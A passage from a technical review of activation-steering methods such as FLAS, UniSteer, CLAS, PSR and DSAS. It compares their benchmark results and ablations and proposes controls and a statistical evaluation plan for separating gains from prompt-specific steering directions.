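A single transformer-style layer, the FlowBlock, predicts the velocity. It adds a time embedding to each token's activation, then applies cross-attention to the request, self-attention to the earlier tokens and a feed-forward network. The velocity is the block's output minus its input. FLAS encodes the request with the steered model's own first two layers. FLAS is thus a v(x, s) system whose changes also depend on the answer so far.

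Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on AxBench requests and example answers, with the same language-modelling loss as HyperSteer. Despite its name, FLAS does not learn to reach target activations, as TruthFlow does. It has two additions to the training. The first is to draw T at random between 0.5 and 2 at each training step, so that the velocities stay useful at different strengths. The second is a diversity penalty, which makes the total loss

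L = L_LM + 0.1 × average of cos(v̄ᵢ, v̄ⱼ)

Here v̄ᵢ is example i's velocity in the last step, averaged over the example's tokens. The penalty averages over all pairs of examples in a batch that have different requests. It discourages the network from pushing in the same direction whatever the request, as HyperSteer's vectors tended to do to some degree.

### Results on AxBench

The table shows AxBench scores for steering at layer 20 of Gemma 2:

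| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

On held-out requests with the 2B model, FLAS scores 0.253 higher than prompting and 0.407 higher than HyperSteer. From held-in to held-out requests, its score falls by 0.010 on the 2B model and 0.072 on the 9B model, much less than HyperSteer's. The FlowBlock has 97.6 million trainable parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model, less than 1/26 of HyperSteer's 2.62 billion and 9.17 billion.

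On the larger model, FLAS and prompting are about equal on held-out requests, with a gap of only 0.022. Jin and colleagues took the scores for the other methods from earlier papers. AxBench does not publish its list of held-out requests, so they set aside 500 of their own and tested on 100 of those. On the smaller model, they found that which 100 requests they chose could easily change the score by up to 0.038. FLAS was at a disadvantage in one respect, because it used T = 2 for all requests, while AxBench tunes the strength of most steering methods for each request.

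FLAS also learned from answers by GPT-4o-mini, the model that judges the test, so it has the same possible advantage over prompting as HyperSteer.

Jin and colleagues chose six sample answers as cases where FLAS succeeds and prompting fails. One question was why stars are hard to see in a city, with "numerical references or identifiers" as the request. FLAS wrote that 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the night sky and credited the figure to a US government agency. For a question about Nietzsche with the same request, it made up a scoring system called HIRS. The judge gave all six answers full marks for following the instruction, but this AxBench score only measures whether an answer stays on topic. Yang and colleagues tested FLAS independently and also measured side effects, which AxBench does not.

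### What brings the gain

To find out which parts matter, Jin and colleagues trained versions of FLAS with one change each and tested them on the same 100 held-out requests, using the 2B model:

| Version | AxBench score |
|---|---|
| Full FLAS, three steps | 1.015 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| Two FlowBlocks | 1.009 |
| Three FlowBlocks | 0.996 |
| No self-attention | 0.969 |
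| No feed-forward network | 0.955 |
| Random starting weights | 0.968 |
| No diversity penalty | 0.932 |
| No access to the request | 0.109 |
| Steering at layer 10 | 1.044 |
| Steering at layer 15 | 0.946 |

The one-step version still beats HyperSteer by 0.229, more than half of the full lead. Like HyperSteer, it makes a single addition, but the addition can differ from token to token. This suggests that varying the addition from token to token helps a good deal, although the two methods also differ in architecture and training.

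Going from one step to three adds another 0.178. Jin and colleagues conclude that steering needs a curved path, but the gain could also come from depth. Three steps pass the activation through the FlowBlock three times, which makes the network that computes the change effectively three times as deep. They did not test a one-step version with three FlowBlocks, which would have the same depth without the repeated steps. Adding FlowBlocks to the three-step version did not help, so depth beyond that point seems unnecessary.

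The effect of self-attention is small and uncertain. Removing it lowers the score by 0.046, which is barely significant at the usual threshold (t = −2.19). The paper includes 14 such comparisons, and one or two could reach significance by chance. FLAS may need little self-attention because a token's activation at layer 20 already contains information from earlier tokens.

FLAS almost stops working without access to the request, because nothing else specifies which of thousands of concepts to add. That test does not measure how much the prompt contributes. Measuring this would require keeping the request and removing the activations, so that each request gets a fixed displacement. Jin and colleagues did not test that version, or an intermediate one that would give each token its own change but compute it only from the token's position and the request.

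The diversity penalty matters more at high strengths. At T = 4, twice the largest value in training, the average fluency rating was 0.85 with the penalty and about 0.2 without it. The concept rating kept rising to 1.33 with the penalty, but levelled off near 1.05 and then fell without it. Even with the penalty, a high strength still reduces fluency, as 0.85 is well below the maximum of 2.

### Curved paths and differences between tokens

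Jin and colleagues also tracked the activations through a ten-step version of FLAS. At T = 2 and T = 3, the later steps had cosine similarities above 0.7 with one another but below 0.25 with the early steps. The activations for all requests first moved in a shared direction, then turned toward a region specific to each request.

The training objective could partly explain this turn. The diversity penalty applies only to the last step, so the early steps can share a direction across requests without being penalized, while the last step has to differ. Measuring the paths of the version without the penalty would show whether they still turn as much.

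The total change also varied from token to token. The average cosine similarity between the changes at two positions in the same text was 0.29, compared with 1 for any method that adds the same vector everywhere. Changes were more similar at positions close together, and changes to prompt tokens resembled each other more than they resembled changes to answer tokens. The paper doesn't report how similar the changes are between two prompts that make the same request, which is the comparison needed to decide whether a stored vector would be enough.

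### More requests and another model

Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on sets of 9; 500; about 1,900; about 5,500; and 16,000 requests. The held-out score rose with each increase, up to the largest set, and overtook prompting between about 1,900 and 5,500 requests. More requests mainly improved the concept rating, while fluency and relevance hardly changed. With few training requests, a higher T partly made up for the lack of data.

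FLAS also scored 0.960 on held-out requests with Qwen3 4B. Jin and colleagues compare this with the 0.762 that prompting achieves on Gemma 2 2B, but Qwen3 4B is a different, larger model and may respond better to prompts. Without a prompting score for Qwen3 4B, the result shows that FLAS works on another model family but not that it beats prompting there.

### The cost of steering every token

HyperSteer does all its extra work before the answer begins. FLAS does less at the start but has to run the FlowBlock three times for every new token. Jin and colleagues measured both on one A100 GPU:

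| Model | Method | Processing the prompt (ms) | Each new token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | No steering | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HyperSteer | 124.1 | 34.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | FLAS | 55.1 | 51.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | No steering | 57.0 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | HyperSteer | 182.3 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | FLAS | 93.6 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, FLAS processes the prompt 69 milliseconds faster than HyperSteer but takes 17 milliseconds longer to generate each token, so HyperSteer is faster for any answer longer than four tokens. Over 128 tokens, FLAS adds about 2.3 seconds to an answer that takes 4.4 seconds without steering. Jin and colleagues had not optimised their code and expect to reduce the slowdown per token from 52 percent to between 25 and 30 percent.

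A later method avoids most of this delay. *DIAL* (2026) describes an adapter that reads the instruction and the 16 most recent steered activations, then predicts a direction u of length 1 and a threshold τ for each token. It first moves the activation to

h + max(0, τ − u·h) u

and then adjusts its length. If u is (1, 0) and τ is 3, an activation of (1, 2) moves to (3, 2), while (5, 2) is already past the threshold and stays where it is. The adapter for Gemma 2 9B has 20.6 million parameters, and the steered model keeps 96 to 99 percent of its normal throughput.

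DIAL needs no example answers. During training, the frozen model predicts the next token once with the written instruction in its prompt and once without it. The adapter learns to reproduce a blend of the two:

p ∝ p_without^(1 − α) × p_with^α

Suppose there are two possible next words, and the instruction raises the probability of the first from 0.1 to 0.4. At α = 1 the target is 0.4, the same as with prompting, and at α = 2 it is 0.8. DIAL therefore learns from prompting, and a user can ask for a weaker or stronger version of the prompt's effect.

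### UniSteer: rebuilding an activation under a new description

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, train a model of what activations look like when a text fits a given description, such as "Be helpful". It is a flow-matching model that learns to turn random noise at time 0 into a realistic activation at time 1. To steer, UniSteer runs this process partly backward from the current activation under a source description, then forward again under the target description:

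a′ = F_{τ→1}(F_{1→τ}(a; source); target)

F moves an activation between the two times in its subscript. The strength is 1 − τ, so UniSteer hardly disturbs the activation when τ is close to 1 and returns it to noise when τ = 0.

This reduces to an ordinary steering vector in a simple case. Suppose the activations for each description form a round cloud with the same spread as the noise, so that the clouds differ only in their centres, μ. At time τ, the cloud has its centre at τμ and a spread of r = √(τ² + (1 − τ)²) times the original. Working through both stages gives

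a′ = a + (1 − τ/r)(μ_target − μ_source)

This is the mean difference times a fixed strength of 0.29 at τ = 0.5 and 1 at τ = 0. UniSteer can adapt the direction to an activation only where the clouds differ in shape as well as in mean.

UniSteer's output depends on the request and on each token's activation, so the prompt affects it too. UniSteer also receives the token's position. In a test with instructions about how an answer should start, its changes to the first tokens aligned much better with the matching CAA direction than its changes in the middle or at the end. UniSteer can therefore concentrate a change where it is needed, which HyperSteer cannot do.

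Shi and colleagues trained one UniSteer model for each of three language models, on about 270,000 examples of character traits, AxBench concepts and formatting rules. The trait scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how strongly answers show evil, sycophancy or hallucination when that trait is the goal. LoReFT is the fine-tuning method from the HyperSteer comparison, trained here separately for each target.

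| Test | Model | No steering | CAA | LoReFT | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | Llama 3.2 1B | 19.4 | 67.3 | 20.8 | 72.0 |
| Traits | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.1 | 28.0 | 54.7 | 77.7 |
| Traits | Qwen2.5 7B | 5.1 | 80.7 | 42.8 | 81.8 |
| Truth-times-info (%) | Llama 3.2 1B | 64.0 | 65.3 | 70.1 | 68.0 |
| Truth-times-info (%) | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.4 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 71.4 |
| Truth-times-info (%) | Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 90.8 |
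| AxBench score | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| AxBench score | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| AxBench score | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

One UniSteer model roughly matches or outperforms separately fitted methods on most of these tests. On traits in the largest model, however, CAA's single vector comes within about one point of UniSteer. The AxBench scores come from only ten requests with ten prompts each, so UniSteer's 0.08 lead over LoReFT on that model could be due to chance.

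On instructions with up to ten formatting rules, UniSteer raised the share of Qwen2.5 7B's answers that met every rule from 10.4 to 13.1 percent. The share stayed at 21.5 percent on instructions with up to five rules. Shi and colleagues suggest that editing can disturb answers that already follow the rules.

These results are hard to compare with those of FLAS. Shi and colleagues include no prompting baseline for the traits or AxBench, and they chose training data to cover every kind of target in the steering tests, so the tests are weak evidence of how UniSteer handles unfamiliar requests. They also tuned the guidance scale, which amplifies the description's influence, separately for each model and benchmark. UniSteer is probably also slower than FLAS. On AxBench, it takes 30 steps backward before going forward again, while FLAS takes three steps in total.

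### HyperTransport: styles for image generators

HyperTransport applies the idea of a hypernetwork to models that generate images from text. Maiorca and colleagues trained it to produce settings for a style such as Art Deco or watercolour. It starts from CLIP, a model that maps texts and images with similar content to nearby points. A small network turns the CLIP embedding of a style description into two lists of numbers, w and b, for each layer it steers, and changes that layer's activations to

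a′ = (1 − λ)a + λ(w ⊙ a + b)

The strength λ runs from 0 to 1. If w is 0.5 and b is 3 for one unit, full strength changes an activation of 2 to 4 but leaves an activation of 6 unchanged. The size of the change therefore depends on the activation, but w and b depend only on the request. A user who asks for watercolour gets the same w and b for a picture of a cat as for one of a harbour. With w = 1, the formula adds λb, an ordinary steering vector.

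Training compares the distribution of steered activations with the distribution produced by descriptions of the style. For each unit, the method sorts both sets of values and averages the gaps between values of the same rank, so it needs no matched pairs of images. If the steered values are 3 and 1 and the target values are 2 and 5, it compares 1 with 2 and 3 with 5, for a loss of 1.5.

Maiorca and colleagues used 618 styles and settings to develop HyperTransport and 158 others to test it. The strongest comparable method, LinEAS, fits w and b from scratch for each style. The table's CLIP scores measure how well an image matches the original prompt and the requested style. The last column gives the time to obtain settings for one new style.

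| Generator | Method | Match with prompt | Match with style | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | No steering | 0.467 | 0.204 | – |
| DMD2 | Prompting | 0.446 | 0.262 | – |
| DMD2 | LinEAS | 0.431 | 0.278 | 936 |
| DMD2 | HyperTransport | 0.416 | 0.280 | 0.258 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | No steering | 0.440 | 0.213 | – |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | Prompting | 0.416 | 0.261 | – |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | LinEAS | 0.398 | 0.264 | 543 |
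| Nitro-1-PixArt | HyperTransport | 0.390 | 0.266 | 0.078 |

HyperTransport expresses new styles as well as LinEAS does but is slightly less faithful to the prompt. It produces the settings 3,600 to 7,000 times faster, excluding the time a language model takes to first expand a style name into 32 descriptions, which can be up to two seconds. With this step included, it is about 400 times faster on DMD2 and 260 times faster on Nitro-1-PixArt.

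Training HyperTransport took about 64 GPU-hours, while fitting LinEAS to all 618 styles would take about 170. At that rate, HyperTransport takes less compute than LinEAS beyond about 230 styles. The corresponding threshold for HyperSteer against ReFT-r1 is similar, at 284 requests. Someone who needs a few dozen fixed styles would do better to fit each one separately.

In a study with 19 people, participants chose the HyperTransport image as the better example of the style in 95 of 285 comparisons and the prompted image in 40, with no preference in the other 150. But they judged prompted images faithful to the original prompt more often, 55 percent of the time compared with 42 percent for HyperTransport. The prompting baseline only added the name of the style to the prompt, so a fuller description might have done better. On a newer generator, FLUX.2 [klein], this baseline matched HyperTransport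 on style (0.271 against 0.267).

Prompting is much worse than λ at setting the strength of a style. When Maiorca and colleagues prompted DMD2 for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of a style, the requested amount had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with the measured amount, compared with 0.98 for λ. HyperTransport can also take an image as input instead of text, because CLIP places both in the same space, although the resulting style is somewhat weaker (0.257 on DMD2).

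### VISTA: a vector for each user

*VISTA* generates one steering vector per user. An encoder turns the user's survey answers into 32 numbers summarising their values, and a hypernetwork turns these numbers into a vector for Llama 3 8B. The method adds this vector to every token at layer 10. The vector depends on neither the prompt nor a written request, so it stays the same for every question the user asks.

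The main test used British and American responses to the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, immigration and trust in science. For each of 848 people not in the training data, VISTA took about 130 answers as input and steered the model to predict the rest. Every question offered two or three statements to choose from.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Steering with the person's own vector | 64.9 |
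| Steering with an average vector | 63.3 |
| Steering with another person's vector | 62.6 |
| The person's answers in the prompt | 62.3 |
| Another person's answers in the prompt | 60.4 |
| Value model alone, without the language model | 78.9 |
| Value model alone, without information about the person | 72.7 |

VISTA beats putting the same answers in the prompt by 2.6 points. Steering with an average vector, which isn't specific to the individual, accounts for about 1 point of this lead. Using the person's own vector instead adds the other 1.6 points.

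The value model alone, which consists of the encoder and a small network that scores each possible answer, reaches 78.9 percent on the same questions, well above the steered language model. Even without any information about the person, it beats the steered model by almost 8 points. Someone who only wants to predict survey answers therefore has no reason to steer a language model. Steering could still be useful for generating free text, but there VISTA uses 16 learned tokens at the start of the input instead of a steering vector. On PrimeX, another survey of opinions and beliefs, these tokens raised agreement with the person's own view by 1.2 points over a version without information about the person.

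Individual vectors can also reduce accuracy. On multiple-choice questions from PrimeX, steering raised accuracy by 11.2 points where a person held a minority view and lowered it by 3.7 points where they agreed with the majority. Majority views were more common, so the net gain was 2.0 points.

VISTA's developers also tried a hypernetwork that reads the prompt through cross-attention, like HyperSteer's. They compared designs by how much more accurate a person's own vector was than someone else's. This advantage was 0.051 for the best design that ignored the prompt and 0.041 for the best one that read it. They tried only two designs that read the prompt, both with shorter vectors than the best design overall, and the margins of error overlap. Still, the results show no sign that reading the prompt helps here, which fits the idea that a person's values stay much the same from one question to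 the next.

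## Separating the effect of a new direction from other gains

A system that gives each prompt its own vector usually differs from a single-vector method in other ways too. IDEEA steers up to 96 attention heads and has an extra setting to tune. HyperSteer's generator is about as large as the model it steers and is trained on 16,000 requests. Any of these differences could produce a gain, and so could varying the steering strength between prompts, even if the direction hardly matters. To tell whether the new direction caused the gain, researchers need controls that change one thing at a time.

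### The controls

| Control | What it rules out or measures |
|---|---|
| Best single vector, with its own search over layers and strengths | A gain that comes from a badly tuned baseline |
| The same vector with a strength that depends on the prompt | A gain from strength alone |
| The system's own vectors, assigned to prompts at random | A gain that doesn't depend on which prompt gets which vector |
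| A fixed map or projection | A gain that needs no clusters or selector |
| A generator without access to the prompt | A gain from training on many requests |
| An ordinary written instruction | Whether steering is worth the trouble |
| An oracle | How much a perfect choice could gain |

The single vector should act at the same layers as the new system, learn from the same data with the same loss, and have its settings searched about as thoroughly. Yin and colleagues searched over 11 values for each of DMAS's two strengths and six values for the number of heads, which makes 726 combinations. A baseline tested only at its default strength would be at a disadvantage.

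For a generator, the adaptive-strength control needs no extra training. Let u be the average direction of the vectors it produces for a request, scaled to length 1, and replace each vector v with (v·u)u. This keeps the part of v along the average direction, including its sign, and removes the rest. If the generator produces (3, 1) for one prompt and (1, 3) for another, both become (2, 2). The strength then needs tuning again, because the new vectors are shorter.

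Random assignment is also easy to run. Shuffling the vectors among prompts with the same request keeps their lengths and average the same and changes only which prompt gets which vector. The VISTA test that steered with another person's vector was a control of this kind. But outperforming random assignment doesn't show that matched vectors are better than a single compromise vector, because a wrong vector can do more harm than the compromise.

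A fixed map, such as SEA's projection, applies the same formula to every activation, but the resulting shift can still differ between prompts. If a fixed map performs as well as a bank, the bank's clusters and selector are unnecessary.

The following invented scores show how the controls divide up a gain:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 50 |
| Single vector, tuned strength | 58 |
| Single vector, adaptive strength | 63 |
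| Bank with adaptive strength, random choice | 60 |
| Bank with adaptive strength, trained selector | 65 |
| Bank with adaptive strength, oracle choice | 74 |

The bank gains 15 points over no steering and 7 over the tuned single vector, but only 2 over the single vector with adaptive strength. Those 2 points are the benefit of using different directions. The oracle shows that a better selector could add up to 9 more.

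An oracle can also overstate the benefit of choosing a vector for each prompt. Suppose it tries five vectors on each prompt and keeps the best answer. If every vector has an independent 50 percent chance of success, the oracle succeeds 97 percent of the time, although no vector suits any prompt better than another. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the vector from one set of sampled answers and scoring it on another.

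### CLAS: a fixed direction with a trained strength

Several recent methods show how much a fixed direction can achieve when its strength adapts. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, introduce CLAS, which changes the activation at every layer to

h′ = h + (w·h + b)d

The direction d has length 1 and stays fixed. The strength, w·h + b, depends on the current activation h and can be negative. For example, with w = (0.5, 0), b = −1 and d = (0, 1), the activation (6, 1) shifts by (0, 2), and the activation (0, 1) shifts by (0, −1).

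The researchers first fit a direction at each layer, usually from 200 labelled prompts. They then freeze the model and the directions, and train w and b on ten prompts with example answers, using the ordinary language-modelling loss.

They tested CLAS on 11 tasks, such as reasoning step by step when the prompt asks for only the final answer, or translating a quotation into Chinese and French when the prompt doesn't name a language. Each task had 50 test prompts. The fixed-strength baseline used the same directions at the same layers, with one strength for all layers, chosen from 20 values. The table shows average scores in percent:

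| Version | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength, chosen by search | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Fixed strength for each layer, trained like CLAS | 36.1 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| CLAS | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Random directions, fixed strength | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| Random directions, CLAS | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |

CLAS gains an average of 13.1 points over the searched fixed strength when the directions come from a kernel-based classifier, and 9.8 points when they come from the mean difference. Neither the training loss nor separate strengths for each layer can explain the gain, because fixed strengths with both advantages do worse than the searched strength (second row).

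The random directions make the result harder to interpret. On Qwen2.5 7B, CLAS with random directions beats well-chosen directions at a fixed strength. The trained weights w must therefore account for much of CLAS's performance. On Llama 3.1 8B, CLAS has about 131,000 trained parameters, compared with one for the searched baseline, so it is partly a small form of fine-tuning.

The gain also depends on the task. CLAS gained 34 points on step-by-step reasoning and 22 on translation, but only 1.5 on making film reviews positive, and it did 5 points worse at producing elaborate vocabulary. A fixed strength was good enough for sentiment and style.

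A written instruction did about as well as CLAS. On the ten tasks with a separate instruction, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 86.8 percent when the prompt stated the task and 86.3 percent with CLAS, which received prompts that left the task out or asked for the opposite. CLAS can also hurt performance more than steering at a fixed strength. Steering Llama 3.1 70B toward refusing toxic requests lowered its average across all 11 tasks by 30 points with CLAS and 8 with a fixed strength. But steering it toward step-by-step reasoning lowered the average by 6 points with CLAS and 14 with a fixed strength.

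Another group has confirmed the main result. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested CLAS on nine models, with nine target languages and 14 behaviours. CLAS beat a constant strength on every model, by 1.3 to 21.9 points, and beat prompting on seven. The group added a penalty that keeps the strength near the best constant value, and results were much worse without it.

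### PSR: copying the effect of a prompt

PSR comes from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, who measured how a written instruction changes a model's activations. The change was large at some tokens, such as sentence boundaries and points where the answer could go either way, and almost zero at others. A constant vector can't reproduce this pattern, so PSR lets the strength vary from token to token:

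h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Unlike CLAS, PSR learns the direction v as well as the strength. The maximum keeps the strength from changing sign, so for a given α PSR can steer in only one direction or not at all.

To train PSR, the researchers first have the model answer prompts that include an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic. They discard answers that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. They then run the model on the remaining answers without the instruction, and train PSR to bring the activations close to what they were with the instruction. Another version trains on the likelihood of the answers instead.

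The design includes a good control, a constant vector trained on the same data with the same loss. The table shows how strongly answers expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers adjusted the strength of every steering method until its answers were as coherent as those from prompting.

| Version | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
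|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

At one layer, adaptive strength adds 15 points on average. But training the constant vector instead of using the mean difference adds 21, and steering all layers instead of one adds 38. With all layers steered, adaptive strength adds less than 1 point on average. A new system that steers many layers could beat a mean-difference vector at one layer by a wide margin even if adapting to the prompt contributed nothing.

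The training loss can matter as much. On AxBench with Gemma 2 9B, a constant vector at layer 20 scores 0.633 when trained on likelihood and 0.903 when trained to match activations. Adding PSR's adaptive strength changes these scores to 0.667 and 0.900. On Gemma 2 2B, however, matching activations lowers the constant vector's score from 0.504 to 0.311, and adaptive strength raises these scores to 0.618 and 0.367.

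### DSAS: steering only where it is needed

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* introduces DSAS, which controls the strength of an existing method. For an added vector v, the formula is

h′ = h + g(h)λv

where λ is the overall strength and g(h) is between 0 and 1. At each layer, a small classifier learns g from 32 examples of unwanted text and 32 neutral ones. It averages the activations over each training text but sets a separate strength for every token when the model runs.

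The goal of the main test was to reduce toxic text while preserving normal ability. The table shows the toxicity percentage at the best setting that raised Wikipedia perplexity by no more than 5 percent and lowered the MMLU score by no more than 3 percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
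| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

DSAS improves both methods on all three models. Because it hardly changes neutral text, an operator can use a higher λ on toxic text with less harm to the model's general ability. LinEAS, also the main method compared with HyperTransport, is a fixed map, and on its own it beats CAA on only one of the three models.

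When Hsu and colleagues tested DSAS on their 11 tasks, it did no better on average than a fixed strength. With the mean difference as the direction, DSAS averaged 65.8 percent and the fixed strength 66.6. They point out that DSAS learns when to steer, not how strongly to steer for the best result. Every prompt in their test needed steering, so learning when to steer could help little. Together, the two results suggest that DSAS is most useful when many prompts need no steering.

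### Fixed directions against changing ones

Each of these three methods has also met a rival whose direction can change, and each time the fixed directions did better.

PSR at all layers scores 0.871 on AxBench with Gemma 2 2B and 1.120 with Gemma 2 9B, while HyperSteer scores 0.742 and 1.091. PSR has an advantage in this comparison because HyperSteer steers only one layer. At one layer, PSR's best scores are 0.618 and 0.900, well below HyperSteer's. On the 2B model, even constant vectors score higher than HyperSteer when applied at all layers, at 0.792. PSR also needs separate training for every request. Yang and colleagues have since tested PSR alongside HyperSteer and measured side effects.

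Gurgurov and colleagues compared CLAS with K-Steering, which takes its directions from the gradients of a trained classifier, on producing a given language and a given behaviour at once. Averaged over nine models, K-Steering scored 43.2 percent, constant vectors 49.6, and CLAS 64.8. Training the CLAS strengths for both goals together raised its score to 82.5, above the 72.4 for prompting. But CLAS is trained on example answers, whereas K-Steering's classifier is trained only to recognise the goals, and this difference may explain CLAS's lead over K-Steering.

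AlphaSteer uses a learned transformation to compute its shift from the activation. In the toxicity table, CAA with DSAS beats it on all three models. However, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* points out that AlphaSteer was designed for refusals and has so many parameters that it may overfit when training data are scarce.

These comparisons show that a constant vector at one layer is too weak a baseline. None of them holds everything else equal, so they don't show that changing the direction is useless.

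### What strength alone cannot do

Suppose a prompt needs a shift z and the steering direction u has length 1. The best possible strength is z·u, and it leaves a squared error of

|z|² − (z·u)²

In the example of safe answers, criminal requests need (4, 0) and medical questions need (0, 4). If u points along the diagonal, the best strength gives every prompt (2, 2), with an error of 8. If u is (1, 0), criminal requests get exactly the right push and medical questions get none. The errors are then 0 and 16, which also average 8. Every other direction gives the same average, so adaptive strength does no better than the single vector here.

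If half the prompts need the shift z and half need −z, the mean shift is zero and a single fixed vector is useless, but one direction is enough if its strength can change sign. Hsu and colleagues showed this within a single answer by asking models to return two edited versions of a document and an exact copy. With one direction per layer, CLAS made the first version negative and the second positive, and left the copy almost unchanged. No fixed strength did well on both versions. PSR and DSAS couldn't do this with one vector, because their strengths don't change sign.

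In Learn-to-Steer's hallucination test, a single direction could push toward "yes" or "no" depending on the sign of its strength, so the method's gain over the mean vector is not evidence that prompts need new directions. Its safety test is better evidence, because refusing and referring someone to an expert are not opposites.

When a method steers several layers, changing only the strengths can change the direction of the total shift. Suppose one layer's direction is (1, 0), the next layer's is (0, 1), and the activation otherwise passes through unchanged. Strengths of 4 and 0 produce a total shift of (4, 0), and strengths of 0 and 4 produce (0, 4). CLAS and all-layer PSR could therefore in principle give both kinds of request the right shift, even though each layer has only one direction. A strict test of strength alone should steer one layer, or use the same varying strength at every layer.

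Heyman and Vandeputte found limits to using a single direction on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about format and language. One-layer PSR raised the share of instructions that Gemma 2 9B followed from 11.4 to 66.1 percent, but a written prompt reached 85.7 percent. For several types of instruction, training hardly reduced the difference between the steered and prompted activations, which suggests that one direction could not reproduce the prompt's effect. Five types include a detail such as the number of sections, and PSR used the same direction whether the instruction asked for two sections or three. Without those five types, one-layer PSR beat prompting on two of the four models, though not on Gemma 2 9B (72.3 against 85.4 percent). These cases mainly support making the vector depend on the request.

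### Controls in six papers

The six main systems come with different controls, and each would benefit from at least one more:

| System | Controls in its paper | Most useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | Single vectors; one vector with adaptive strength; several vectors at constant strength; a random direction; worked examples in the prompt | The same number of vectors, fitted to random groups of questions |
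| DMAS | All truthfulness vectors combined into one; each type of vector removed; banks built from other data | A single vector with its own search over heads and strengths |
| IDEEA | Single vectors; a fixed projection; matching removed; written prompts in the dictator game | Random choice among the stored directions |
| L2S | Mean vector; refusal vector; random vector; oracle | One direction with a signed, adaptive strength |
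| HyperSteer | Separately trained vectors; a generator without the prompt; a written prompt | Each request's average vector, used on every prompt |
| FLAS | HyperSteer; a written prompt; no access to the request; fewer steps | A change computed from the request alone |

ACT comes closest to isolating the effect of direction, because Wang and colleagues tested adaptive strength with one vector and with several. HyperSteer has the best test of whether giving the generator access to the prompt helps, although the generators it compares also differ in other ways.

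### An evaluation plan

TruthfulQA is a convenient example because its questions fall into 38 categories, such as conspiracies and logical falsehoods. An experimenter can divide the questions into five parts at random, fit the vectors and the selector on three parts, choose all settings on the fourth, and test on the fifth, rotating until each part has been the test set. The experimenter then repeats the whole procedure with a second division that keeps all the questions in a category in the same part.

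The random split measures performance on new questions about familiar topics, and the category split measures performance on new topics. A selector that has only learned to recognise the topics in its bank can do well on the random split and fail on the category split.

Anything learned from data, including the clusters, the number of vectors and the threshold for using none, must be set using only the training and tuning data. For part of their comparison, Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the full evaluation set, which they acknowledge may inflate the results. Every method should also get the same number of trials in its search. It helps to include Yang and colleagues' random control, which shuffles examples between the wanted and unwanted groups before computing the mean difference. This shows what the fitting procedure produces when the labels are meaningless.

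Run the tuned single vector, the single vector with adaptive strength, the full system, the full system with shuffled vectors, and a written instruction on the same test prompts. For each prompt i, subtract the single vector's score from the full system's score to get the difference Dᵢ. With n prompts, an average difference D̄ and a standard deviation s, the 95 percent interval is approximately

D̄ ± 1.96 s/√n

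Suppose there are 400 prompts, and each answer is right or wrong. The single vector gets 240 right and the full system gets 264. Both are right on 204, only the full system is right on 60, and only the single vector is right on 36. The average difference is 6 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences, s, is 0.486. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 10.8 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Treating the two sets of answers as independent would give a wider interval, −0.7 to 12.7 points, because it ignores how often both systems are right or wrong on the same prompt.

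For the category split, the confidence interval should be calculated from category averages instead of individual prompts, because questions on the same topic tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 400 prompts cover 20 topics with 20 prompts each, and the average difference for a topic has a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error is then 15/√20, or 3.4 points. With only 20 topics, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.09, so the interval around the same 6-point gain runs from −1 to 13 points and now includes zero. Adding new topics would narrow the interval more than adding questions on the same 20.

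The same calculation should then compare the full system with the single vector at adaptive strength. If that interval includes zero, the experiment has not shown that changing the direction helps, even if the gain over the ordinary single vector is large.

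## Side effects and unfamiliar prompts in independent tests

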